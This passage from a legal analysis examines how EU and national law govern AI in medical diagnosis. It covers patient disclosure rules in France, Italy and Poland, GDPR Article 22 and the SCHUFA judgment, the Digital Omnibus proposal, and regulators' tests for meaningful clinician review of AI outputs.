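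Both articles concern only the fact that AI is in use. The GDPR's information rights and the AI Act's right to an explanation are separate and have their own conditions.

### Express rules in France, Italy and Poland

Three EU countries have gone further than the AI Act and adopted rules on telling patients about AI in their care, but these rules differ on almost every practical point.

| | France | Italy | Poland |
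|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public Health Code, Article L.4001-3 (2021) | Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Code of Medical Ethics, Article 12 (in force since 2025) |
| Who must inform the patient | The professional who decides to use the device must make sure that the patient has been informed | Not stated | The doctor |
| What the patient must learn | That the device is in use and, where appropriate, the resulting interpretation | That AI technologies are in use | That AI will be used in diagnosis or treatment |
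| When | Not stated expressly | Not stated | Before use |
| Consent to the AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Final decision | Not stated | Always with doctors | Always with the doctor |
| Breach | No penalty in the article | No penalty in the article | The doctor may be held liable |

#### France

The French rule comes from Article 17 of the 2021 bioethics law, in the final text of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. It covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from massive data, when a professional uses them for prevention, diagnosis or care. It would not cover a calculator that applies fixed rules, or software that is not a medical device. The professional does not have to inform the patient personally, so a colleague or a leaflet might be enough. The patient must also be "warned of the resulting interpretation" where appropriate (in French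 Business Law's translation), but the article does not explain when this is appropriate.

The drafting history makes it less certain when patients must be told. In May 2021 the Assemblée adopted *Amendement no 1042*, by its rapporteur (Berta, 2021), which required that the patient be informed beforehand ("au préalable"). The final text omits those words but still requires that the patient "has been informed", which suggests that patients should be told before the AI is used. A hospital that told patients afterwards could argue that parliament had dropped the explicit requirement to do so beforehand.

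Another amendment in the records of the Assemblée nationale, proposed by a federation of LGBT associations, would have set out how professionals obtain free and informed consent when they use an algorithm. The final article contains no such rule. It gives French patients a right to know about the AI but no separate right to refuse it.

French commentators often read the article as a guarantee of human control. In Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu describes it as a "human guarantee" that keeps people in control of the machine. Fasan also reads it this way. The wording supports this reading only indirectly. Professionals must know about the data processing and have access to the patient's data and the results, and designers must make sure that users can understand how the algorithm works. These conditions help a doctor check the AI, but the article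 does not require a doctor to make the decision.

Although the article contains no penalty, French health authorities treat the duty as real. The national health authority, Haute Autorité de santé (2025), describes it as a right to information for both patients and professionals. Its leaflet for patients states that professionals must inform them when they use AI in their care (Haute Autorité de santé, 2026). The authority has also added criteria on AI to its certification of hospitals. Under one criterion, reproduced by the regional medicines and devices agency OMEDIT Île-de-France, staff who use AI decision aids should make sure that the patient has been informed. A hospital that does not inform its patients therefore risks a poor assessment, but this does not help the individual patient.

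The health authority and the data protection authority CNIL have drafted a more detailed guide for hospitals and professionals, *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (2026). The public consultation on the draft ran from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026) from AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group.

#### Italy

Article 7(3) of Italy's Law 132/2025 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) gives the person concerned the right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. The bill, as Fasan described it before the law was passed, also included a right to know about the AI's diagnostic and therapeutic benefits and the logic of its decisions, but the enacted paragraph leaves out both.

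The sentence does not specify who must inform the patient or how. Article 8 of the same law expressly allows a general website notice when researchers reuse data without direct identifiers. Article 7 has no such permission, which suggests that a notice on a hospital's website is not enough and that patients in care should receive something more personal.

Article 3(5) of the Italian law rules out new obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, and the AI Act does not require doctors to tell patients about diagnostic AI. A hospital could conclude that Article 7(3) does not require it to tell a patient about AI used on a chest scan, but the right to be informed would then have almost no effect in healthcare, the field parliament wrote it for. Article 3(5) is probably better read as protecting companies from extra rules on their AI systems and leaving the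 relationship between hospital and patient to health law. The text does not settle this, so an Italian patient who was not informed cannot be sure of winning a claim.

Article 7(5) is much clearer. It provides that AI systems support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and that the decision always remains with members of the medical profession.

#### Poland

Poland has the most demanding rule, which doctors set themselves in their code of medical ethics. *Art. 12*, a commentary by the national chamber of physicians (Naczelna Izba Lekarska), sets out four conditions for using AI. The doctor must tell the patient that AI will be used, obtain the patient's informed consent to it, use only algorithms certified and authorised for medical use, and make the final diagnostic and therapeutic decision. A congress of doctors adopted the new code on 18 May 2024 under the law on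 medical chambers, and it took effect on 1 January 2025 (Naczelna Izba Lekarska, *Kodeks Etyki Lekarskiej*, 2024).

The president of Naczelna Izba Lekarska warned in a statement that any doctor who uses an AI algorithm without informing the patient may be held liable. Since the rule is part of a professional code, this presumably means primarily disciplinary proceedings. The code binds individual doctors but not the manufacturer, and it affects the hospital only through the doctors who work there.

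Article 12 lacks the white paper's exception for minor uses. Read literally, it requires a doctor to obtain consent to use a smart thermometer that contains an AI algorithm and helps with a diagnosis. This works only if the doctor knows which devices contain AI and care without AI is available to patients who refuse it. If a hospital cannot separate the AI from a scanner, for example, it can offer those patients only a different scanner or no scan. CPME foresaw this difficulty when it asked the Council of Europe to say that patients should be able to refuse AI "where possible".

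### What patients want and what disclosure does

Under a patient-based standard, whether AI is material depends partly on what patients think. Pruski uses a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC to suggest that many people in the UK might not want a robot to operate on them, but also cites a 2021 American survey that found generally favourable attitudes to AI in health care. Cohen doubted that "AI-phobia" was widespread. These sources are several years old, and a person's general opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether they would refuse a particular scan.

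A better test is whether people choose differently once they know more. In a study of AI note-taking, where software drafts the record of a consultation, the share of patients who consented reportedly fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when they were told more. Information that changes so many decisions looks material on any patient-based test.

A fall in consent does not prove that patients understood the choice better, because a long description of remote risks can put people off a procedure that is good for them. The result may also not apply to image analysis, since note-taking software handles a private conversation, which may worry patients more. Still, the fall in consent with more information suggests that the details matter. A bare notice that AI is in use, which is all that Italy's Article 7(3) clearly guarantees, might leave out the facts that would have changed a patient's mind.

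In the note-taking example, whether patients must be told depends on the wording of each national rule. French law would probably not cover such software, because a program that only drafts notes is not normally a medical device. The Italian right covers any use of AI technologies in health care. In Poland the answer would depend on whether note-taking counts as part of diagnosis or treatment.

There is less evidence from diagnosis. Ursin and colleagues searched the literature in January 2021 for studies of AI in diabetic eye disease that described the consent process. They screened 401 titles and abstracts and read 53 papers in full. Only four dealt with how researchers or clinicians obtained consent, and none specified what patients had been told.

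Ursin and colleagues note that patients often fail to understand standard consent information, and that videos, interactive material and asking patients to repeat the explanation in their own words all help. The regional medical chamber in Łódź, Okręgowa Izba Lekarska w Łodzi, considers both patients' and doctors' knowledge of AI to be limited. CPME doubts that doctors can always explain what an AI system is, and would limit their duty to explaining why and how they use it. That limit seems sensible, since most patients need to know what the system does in their own case more than a definition of machine learning.

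### Disclosure in the three hospital arrangements

In arrangement A, the argument from materiality is weak, because a radiologist reads every scan and the patient can do little with the information. The AI Act does not require the hospital to tell the patient about the AI. A French hospital must still make sure the patient knows, an Italian patient has a right to know, and a Polish doctor needs the patient's consent. If the Polish patient refuses, the radiologist can read the scan without the software's mark, as long as the software can be turned off for one patient.

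In arrangement B, the material fact is that the software may file the scan without anyone looking at it. A notice that "our radiologists work with AI" might satisfy the Italian right to know that AI is in use, and perhaps the French rule too, but it would mislead every patient whose scan the software filed. An honest notice would explain before the scan that a radiologist reads only the scans the software rates suspicious. The result would then state whether a radiologist had read the scan or the software had filed it.

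Such a notice could sometimes prevent harm. Suppose the patient with the missed tumour keeps coughing. If the results letter contains only "your scan was normal", the patient has a reason to wait. Adding "no radiologist has looked at this scan" would give the patient or the family doctor a reason to ask for a human reading. But disclosure works here only for patients who have symptoms, understand the letter and act on it, and a patient without symptoms would probably not act on it.

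Italian and Polish law may rule out arrangement B altogether. If doctors must always make the diagnostic decision, the software cannot rate a scan normal and close the case. The hospital could reply that its doctors made the decision in advance when they approved the threshold for filing scans. But that is a strained reading of "always", because no doctor has decided anything about the individual patient.

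Arrangement C meets the conditions of the materiality argument most fully, since the patient would expect a doctor and gets only software. Telling the patient would not satisfy the Italian and Polish rules, because no doctor makes the decision. The French article does not forbid the arrangement and may not guarantee that the patient hears about it, because its duty falls on the health professional who decides to use the device. If the hospital's managers introduced the software and it sends results automatically, it is unclear which professional, if any, has to make sure that the patient knows.

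## When a medical decision counts as automated under the GDPR

Italian law and the Polish code of medical ethics reserve the final decision for doctors. In countries without such a rule, the main legal limit on software that acts alone is Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22(1) gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, contained a version of this right. According to van Kolfschooten, the directive's drafters wanted people to keep some influence over decisions about them and to stop decision-makers from shifting responsibility onto machines.

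### The three conditions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, in its explanatory preamble, extends the term to "a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Software that delivers a dose of insulin, or rates a scan normal and closes the case, takes a measure in this sense. A number alone is harder to classify. If software gives a lung nodule a high probability of being malignant and a doctor then orders a biopsy, either the probability or the biopsy order could count as the decision.

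According to van Kolfschooten, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, counts human involvement in a decision only when it is meaningful. At a minimum, the person must be competent and able to change the result. On this reading, a hospital could not avoid Article 22 by having a clerk press a button, although the article's word "solely", taken literally, would allow it.

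Medical results rarely have legal effects, but many of them affect patients significantly. Van Kolfschooten argues that a skin cancer diagnosis does so whether it is right or wrong, because later treatment depends on it. It makes more sense to judge the effect by the type of decision than by the individual result, because a hospital cannot know in advance which of its normal results are correct. A correct normal result may change nothing for a healthy patient, but a normal result also ends the investigation, which delays treatment for a patient with a tumour. Software that picks appointment times would usually have no comparable effect.

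### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in a dispute about credit. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

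The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was in itself an automated decision. The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, that a score is a decision under Article 22 if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person.

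The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, stresses that this finding was important, because without it a score is less clearly a decision at all.

The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank would have to explain it but generally could not, because it did not have the information. (In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court dealt with how much a company must explain.)

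In a part of the judgment that may matter more to patients, the CJEU held that Article 22(1) contains "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. The phrase "right not to be subject to" could otherwise be read as protecting only people who object. A hospital that lets software make a decision covered by Article 22(1) without a valid exception therefore breaks the law from the start, even if the patient never learns that the software exists.

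### A score used by the hospital's own doctors

*SCHUFA* involved two organisations, one that calculated the score and one that acted on it. In a hospital, the software's output usually goes to a radiologist employed by the institution that runs the software. The CJEU limited its holding to circumstances like those before it, and it referred expressly to three parties in its argument about the gap in protection.

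That argument is weaker in a hospital. As the controller, the hospital is responsible for both the software's output and the diagnosis, so the patient always has someone to ask. The hospital may still not understand how the software works as the manufacturer does. Treating the score as a decision would not solve this, because a manufacturer that only runs the software on the hospital's behalf is not the controller, and the duty to explain would still fall on the hospital.

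The Court's broad definition of "decision", however, does not depend on how many organisations take part. If one hospital sends its scans to an outside company for scoring, another runs the same software in-house, and the radiologists in both follow the scores equally closely, it would be odd for Article 22 to protect only the first hospital's patients. Van Kolfschooten reads the judgment this way, and argues that software's advice on whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial can count as a "decision" even though a health professional makes the final selection.

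This seems right, but showing that doctors draw strongly on the score remains a problem. How often they agree with it is poor evidence. Suppose the software and a radiologist, working separately, each classify 97 of 100 scans correctly as suspicious or normal. They will agree on at least 94 scans even if the radiologist never sees the software's output. Better evidence comes from scans the software gets wrong. If radiologists miss many more tumours after seeing a false "normal" than when they read the same scans unaided, they are drawing strongly on the software. This is much harder to measure than how often a bank refuses applicants with low scores.

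A required signature does not settle whether a medical decision is automated. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, count anyone who must sign off on a result as a human in the loop, however routine the signature. They note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. For them, whether that person judges independently of the machine or forms a judgment through it is a separate question. Under the European Data Protection Board's test of meaningful involvement, independence should matter more than the signature.

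### The exceptions and the stricter rule for health data

Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the decision is based on health data, Article 22(4) also requires either the patient's explicit consent to the use of those data under Article 9(2)(a) or a law serving a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). In either case, the hospital must have suitable safeguards for the patient's rights.

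The care exception in Article 9(2)(h) is not on this list. It covers software that assists a radiologist, but a hospital may not rely on it to let the same software decide alone.

| Exception in Article 22(2) | What health data require in addition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a contract | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | A private clinic sells scan readings by AI alone |
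| Authorised by law | The same, though one law could do both jobs | A screening law lets software report normal scans |
| Explicit consent to the decision | The same, though one statement could cover both | A patient chooses an AI reading over a radiologist's |

Van Kolfschooten appears to treat a contract as sufficient once the hospital has any valid ground for using the health data. The wording of Article 22(4) is stricter, because it applies to every decision that Article 22(2) would otherwise permit.

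Consent is hard to rely on, because patients have no real choice if software is the only way to get their scans read. To give them one, the hospital would need radiologists for everyone who declines, which would reduce the savings that probably led it to automate.

A law authorising the automated decision avoids this problem, but a general statute on hospitals would hardly be enough. Under *SCHUFA*, the authorising law must itself contain safeguards, including measures to minimise errors and at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. It must also comply with the GDPR's general principles. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision on credit scoring because the provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. A health law that merely allowed hospitals to use AI could have a similar defect, since it would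 not authorise the AI to decide alone.

### The health-conformant reading and its problems

Van Kolfschooten proposes a "health-conformant" reading of the GDPR, centred on Article 22, which interprets the regulation in light of patients' rights. Rather than a general ban on automated medical decisions, she seeks conditional rights and safeguards that could eventually develop into an EU-wide patients' right not to be subject to such decisions.

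Van Kolfschooten's main reason is that no other law gives patients this right. The right to physical integrity lets a patient refuse an autonomous robot operation, but it does not guarantee a human surgeon instead. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions by default, which could stop a system from refusing someone emergency care because of their medical history. She also values the GDPR's requirement that systems be designed to let people exercise their rights. For instance, an AI insulin pump could record whether food or exercise led to a particular dose and let the patient ask for more information.

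Van Kolfschooten leaves open whether Article 22 covers systems that only assist doctors, and expects courts to decide case by case. Doctors can reject the software's diagnosis, which is only advice, but she cites evidence that many trust it more than their own judgment. If that is enough to make their involvement meaningless, Article 22 could cover much of the AI in hospitals today.

It is a stretch to call a decision "solely" automated under Article 22 when a doctor has looked at the scan, even if the doctor gave too much weight to the software. Article 22 is also a prohibition, so a hospital has to know in advance whether it applies. The hospital cannot know that if the answer depends on how much a radiologist trusted the software in a particular case.

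The most serious difficulty comes from Article 22(4). The more systems Article 22 covers, the more often hospitals need explicit consent or a special law. Few hospitals could wait for parliament to pass one, so most would hand out consent forms, and van Kolfschooten herself doubts that such forms protect patients. In some cases nobody could sign one. A defibrillator arguably makes a solely automated decision based on health data when it analyses an unconscious patient's heart rhythm and delivers a shock by itself. Article 9(2)(c) of the GDPR contains an exception for protecting the life of someone who cannot consent, but Article 22(4) does not include it.

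Van Kolfschooten concedes that these rights have other limits. Patients often cannot find out that a decision was automated, and objecting to automation does not guarantee a different result. The rights also tend to come late, after a robot has operated or a missed diagnosis has delayed treatment.

A narrower version of her reading avoids most of these problems. Courts could interpret "decision" broadly, as the CJEU did, and ask whether a competent person examined the individual patient's case before the result took effect. This would protect patients whose cases no clinician has examined, without making every over-trusted tool unlawful. It would still cover a doctor who signs reports without looking at the scans. The defibrillator would remain a problem that only the legislator can properly solve.

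### Applying the conditions to the three arrangements

Article 22 of the GDPR normally does not apply when software marks scans but a radiologist reads every scan and can reject the marks. If the hospital schedules so many scans that the radiologist can only confirm the marks, the decisions would in effect be automated, even though the official procedure would be the same.

In arrangement B, the legal position depends on the software's rating. A scan rated suspicious goes to a radiologist, so the final decision is not solely automated. When the software files a scan as normal, nobody else looks at it and the investigation ends. All three conditions are then met, and the hospital needs explicit consent or a suitable law. Because the hospital cannot know beforehand which scans the software will file, it would have to ask every patient for consent before the scan.

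The hospital could not convincingly argue that filing a scan involves no decision. After *SCHUFA*, the concept of a decision covers any act that significantly affects the person, and the patient will rely on the result they receive.

As under the Italian and Polish rules, doctors' approval of the threshold for filing scans does not help much. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, which shapes future decisions but contributes nothing to the individual one. Rechecking a sample of the filed scans every month has the same problem. Radiologists may improve the software's future performance, but the patients have already received their results. If the hospital held back all results until the check was complete, radiologists could still correct those in the sample, but not the others.

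Arrangement C meets all three conditions for every patient, including those who receive a false alarm.

### Devices that act without a clinician

Arrangement B already exists as a commercial product, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. ChestLink writes final reports on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit announced in 2022 that the device had received a CE mark in class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices.

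DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, examines magnified photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. In its autonomous form, it can rule out cancer and allow a patient to be discharged without a dermatologist seeing the photograph. In 2025 the company announced a CE mark in class III, the highest risk class. That May, NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, supported using DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. DERM's use in England is of little help in interpreting EU data protection law, because the United Kingdom is no longer bound by it.

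A CE mark is not evidence that hospitals in the EU let a device work alone. The EU's device database, EUDAMED, covers devices and their certificates, not how each hospital uses the devices.

A hospital that lets ChestLink report normal X-rays by itself is using the device as its manufacturer intends, but it still needs an exception under Article 22. The CE mark does not satisfy the exception for decisions "authorised by Union law", because it applies to the device, not to decisions made with it. The Medical Device Regulation does not authorise a hospital to make automated decisions about its patients, and it contains no right to human intervention.

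DERM raises the same issue when it clears a patient, as does IDx-DR, the software for diabetic eye disease. A general practitioner may give the patient the result in person, but one who cannot interpret the retinal image cannot check the result, so their presence probably does not make the human involvement meaningful.

### The paradox of human presence

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so most clinical AI falls outside it because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, sees a paradox in this, since the human oversight that should protect patients may also weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

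Suppose the hospital in arrangement B worries about Article 22 and asks a radiologist to approve each scan that the software would have filed. The radiologist has a few seconds for each one. If this counts as meaningful involvement, the prohibition no longer applies and the hospital needs neither explicit consent nor a special law. Patients then lose the right to demand human intervention and to contest the decision under Article 22(3), as well as the GDPR's guarantee of meaningful information about the logic involved.

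When the radiologist really examines the scan, the patient is mostly better off with that review than with a right to complain afterwards, since the radiologist can find a tumour before the letter goes out. The patient still loses something, because the software may have influenced the radiologist and contributed to a mistake that neither the radiologist nor the patient can explain.

If the review is a formality, the paradox should not arise in law, because the decision is still solely automated and the patient keeps every right. In practice, the patient receives the same letter whether or not the review was a formality, and cannot tell how long anyone looked at the scan. The GDPR's accountability principle requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. A hospital that relies on its radiologists' involvement to show that a decision was not solely automated should therefore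 have to produce evidence of that involvement, such as reading times and the number of results they changed. But somebody has to ask for this evidence first, and most patients have no reason to do so.

The rule also gives hospitals an incentive to add a hurried reviewer, even one who catches few errors, because this can be cheaper than obtaining valid consent and keeping a human alternative available. Legislators could remove the incentive by making patients' rights depend on how much the AI influenced the decision instead of on whether a person took part.

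### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the Commission did so without a full impact assessment.

The proposal would replace the right in Article 22(1) with a statement that a decision may be solely automated "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

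EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection is partly right, because the new wording starts from what controllers may do, and courts might read the exceptions more generously. But the words "only where" still rule out every other case, which is close to what the CJEU held in *SCHUFA*. The change to the contract exception is more substantial, because companies could no longer fail the test merely because a human decision was possible.

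National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have resisted the new structure. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council compromise appeared to drop it. The Council's compromise text of 21 May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject to" such a decision. It keeps the stricter rule for health data, which would become paragraph 3. Its preamble still includes the point that a decision may be automated even if a human could also make it.

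The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, summarises its main points without mentioning Article 22, so the May text remains the better guide to what governments want on this issue. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Its members have much to settle first, since *Ranking*, by the European privacy group noyb, counts more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and electronic privacy. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in full in December 2026.

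Even the Commission's version would change little for most hospitals, because it replaces only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and leaves the rule on health data in place. A private clinic could argue more easily that its contract with a patient requires an AI reading even when a radiologist is available, but it would still need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

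## What makes a clinician's involvement meaningful

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a hospital's software often depends on whether a doctor plays a meaningful part in the decision. The term "human in the loop" is little help in determining this, because people use it both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

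### In the loop, on the loop and human oversight

Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if that person does nothing. If the process then produces no decision, the person is in the loop and works like a gate that has to open. If the system decides anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is on the loop and works more like a switch.

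Suppose the chest-scan software drafts a report on each scan. In one workflow, every draft waits until a radiologist approves it. In another, the report goes out after ten minutes unless a radiologist objects. On a normal day the radiologist may do the same work in both. But if an emergency takes the radiologist away for an hour, reports pile up in the first workflow and go out without review in the second. A well-known scale of automation levels from 2000 places these designs next to each other, as levels five and six. Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, because the human is no longer necessary in the second.

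In arrangement B, nobody is in the loop for the scans that the software files. The hospital could put a radiologist on the loop by having them review the filed scans each evening, before any letters go out, with the power to pull scans back. Baum and Laux would count this as real-time supervision despite the delay, since the radiologist can still act before the result takes effect.

Human oversight is a standard that a person's role has to meet, and Article 14 of the AI Act makes it a legal requirement for high-risk systems. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is a person on the loop whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who can monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A radiologist does not become an overseer merely by having to approve every report.

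Hospitals will often want the same radiologist to use the AI's mark to make a diagnosis and to notice when the software goes wrong. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these jobs, because working inside a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it. They suggest adding someone elsewhere in the organisation who looks at patterns across many decisions. That person might notice that the software has missed more tumours since the hospital changed its scanner, which no radiologist could see from a single scan.

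### Whether supervision can protect better than presence

Baum and Laux also claim that supervising a decision well from outside can protect people better than having a human involved in it. Someone who approves everything might satisfy the literal wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, but not Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight.

Two hypothetical hospitals each use software that rates 600 scans normal a day, and each has one hour of a radiologist's time to spend on them. In the first, the radiologist approves all 600, at six seconds each. In the second, the software files the scans, and the radiologist spends three minutes on each of the 20 with the least certain ratings. If most of the missed tumours are among those 20, the second hospital will find more of them. But if the software gave the missed tumours high-confidence normal ratings, the second radiologist never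 sees them, while the first has at least a slim chance of catching them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common false assumptions about oversight, including that automated systems will hand over to a person in unusual cases. Systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle reliably. The second hospital would therefore need another way to find errors, such as adding some randomly chosen scans to the 20.

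The comparison is also between good supervision and poor review by a clinician in the loop. A radiologist who examines every scan carefully is in the loop too, and Baum and Laux give no reason to think supervision would work better than that. The first hospital's six-second approvals would probably not count as meaningful involvement, so both hospitals might need explicit consent or a special law, even if the second was safer.

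### The regulators' tests

The common starting point is the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on automated decisions, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) quotes in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the guidelines, the reviewer must be competent and able to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller's data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, should record how far people are involved and at what stage.

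The EDPS adopts four necessary conditions from academic work. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. In May 2026 the EDPS turned its analysis into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which is expressly not a formal test of compliance.

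The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to the press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it covers the same four areas as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The guidance leaves open what counts as a decision and when a decision affects someone significantly. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the consultation wanted the guidance's legal status clarified.

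These texts differ in detail, but they come down to five conditions.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it could fail for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knowledge of the decision and of the system's weaknesses | Nobody has explained which tumours the software tends to miss |
| Authority | Permission to change the result, in practice as well as on paper | Managers question every disagreement with the software |
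| Information | All relevant data, including data the system did not use | The screen shows the rating but not the patient's earlier scans |
| Time | A workload that allows a real assessment | The schedule leaves a few seconds per scan |
| Independence | A judgment that does not simply follow the system's | The AI's rating appears before the image |

#### Competence and information

One useful test of competence in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft is whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. A radiologist reading chest scans would pass, but a general practitioner using IDx-DR usually would not. Understanding the algorithm is a separate skill, and the authority accepts that in medicine one person may not be able to master both. It suggests a "team in the loop", in which decision-makers work with colleagues who can evaluate the system.

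Reviewers also need to be able to use information that the algorithm lacks. If they cannot, the decision could still count as solely automated, according to the Dutch draft. A radiologist who knows that a patient has been coughing blood can look again at a scan that the software rated normal, but one who sees only the image and the rating has less information to judge it by.

More explanation from the software does not necessarily solve this problem. The EDPS points out that explanations tend to clarify routine results and may not reveal that a case is outside the system's competence. A plausible explanation can then make a reviewer more confident in a wrong result.

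#### Authority and time

Poland's public employment offices show how people can have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much support each would get. Advisers could change the classification but rarely did. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft adds that a trainer had warned staff not to correct the profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

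A hospital could create the same pressure by accident if it required radiologists to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it, because agreeing would then be easier. The EDPS checklist also includes the power to stop the whole system, without reprisals, when an operator suspects a systemic fault. The Dutch authority expects organisations to check the quality of reviewers' work, but not to punish them for disagreeing with the system.

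No regulator sets a minimum reading time. The Dutch authority considers setting one impossible because the right amount depends on the decision. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that people on oversight duty do nothing else. That rule would matter in many hospitals, where a radiologist may also be answering the telephone. Hospitals will probably find the time requirement the hardest condition to accept, since they often bought the software to save time.

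#### Independence

The order in which people see information affects their judgment. The EDPS therefore proposes that auditors consider whether reviewers should record their own assessment before seeing the system's. The Dutch authority suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm, and mixing randomly chosen cases with those the algorithm selected. These measures take up time that automation is meant to save.

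Briefly hiding a system's result may not be enough to secure an independent judgment from a clinician who has worked with the system for years. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises early-warning software in intensive care and has gradually learned to judge danger by the software's criteria. The clinician can still override an alert, but may miss the same patients the software misses. A second doctor who has worked with the same product for as long would not be a fully independent check either.

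A reviewer may also share the organisation's interests too closely. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax and welfare records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Officials were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were as likely to follow unfair AI recommendations as fair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A radiologist has professional duties to patients that a lending officer does not have to borrowers, but a department with a long waiting list can still reward speed.

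### The *Uber* and *Ola* rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind on 4 April 2023, in two cases that drivers brought against ride-hailing companies. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers asked for information about how it had reached those decisions. Uber replied that its risk team in Kraków investigated each case manually after receiving a signal of possible fraud.

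According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023), the court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' work was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers won on their requests for information about automated decisions, while the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse.

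In the second case, Ola's drivers wanted to know about its "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how it allocated rides. The court again required meaningful monitoring, not a token act, and ordered Ola to provide the information. According to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* (2023), the information had to be complete enough for the drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

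Uber lost largely for lack of proof, and a hospital without records of its radiologists' reviews could lose for the same reason. But the lack of personal contact should count for less in radiology, because a radiologist can often check a scan properly without speaking to the patient, whereas an accused driver may have an innocent explanation that only the driver can give.

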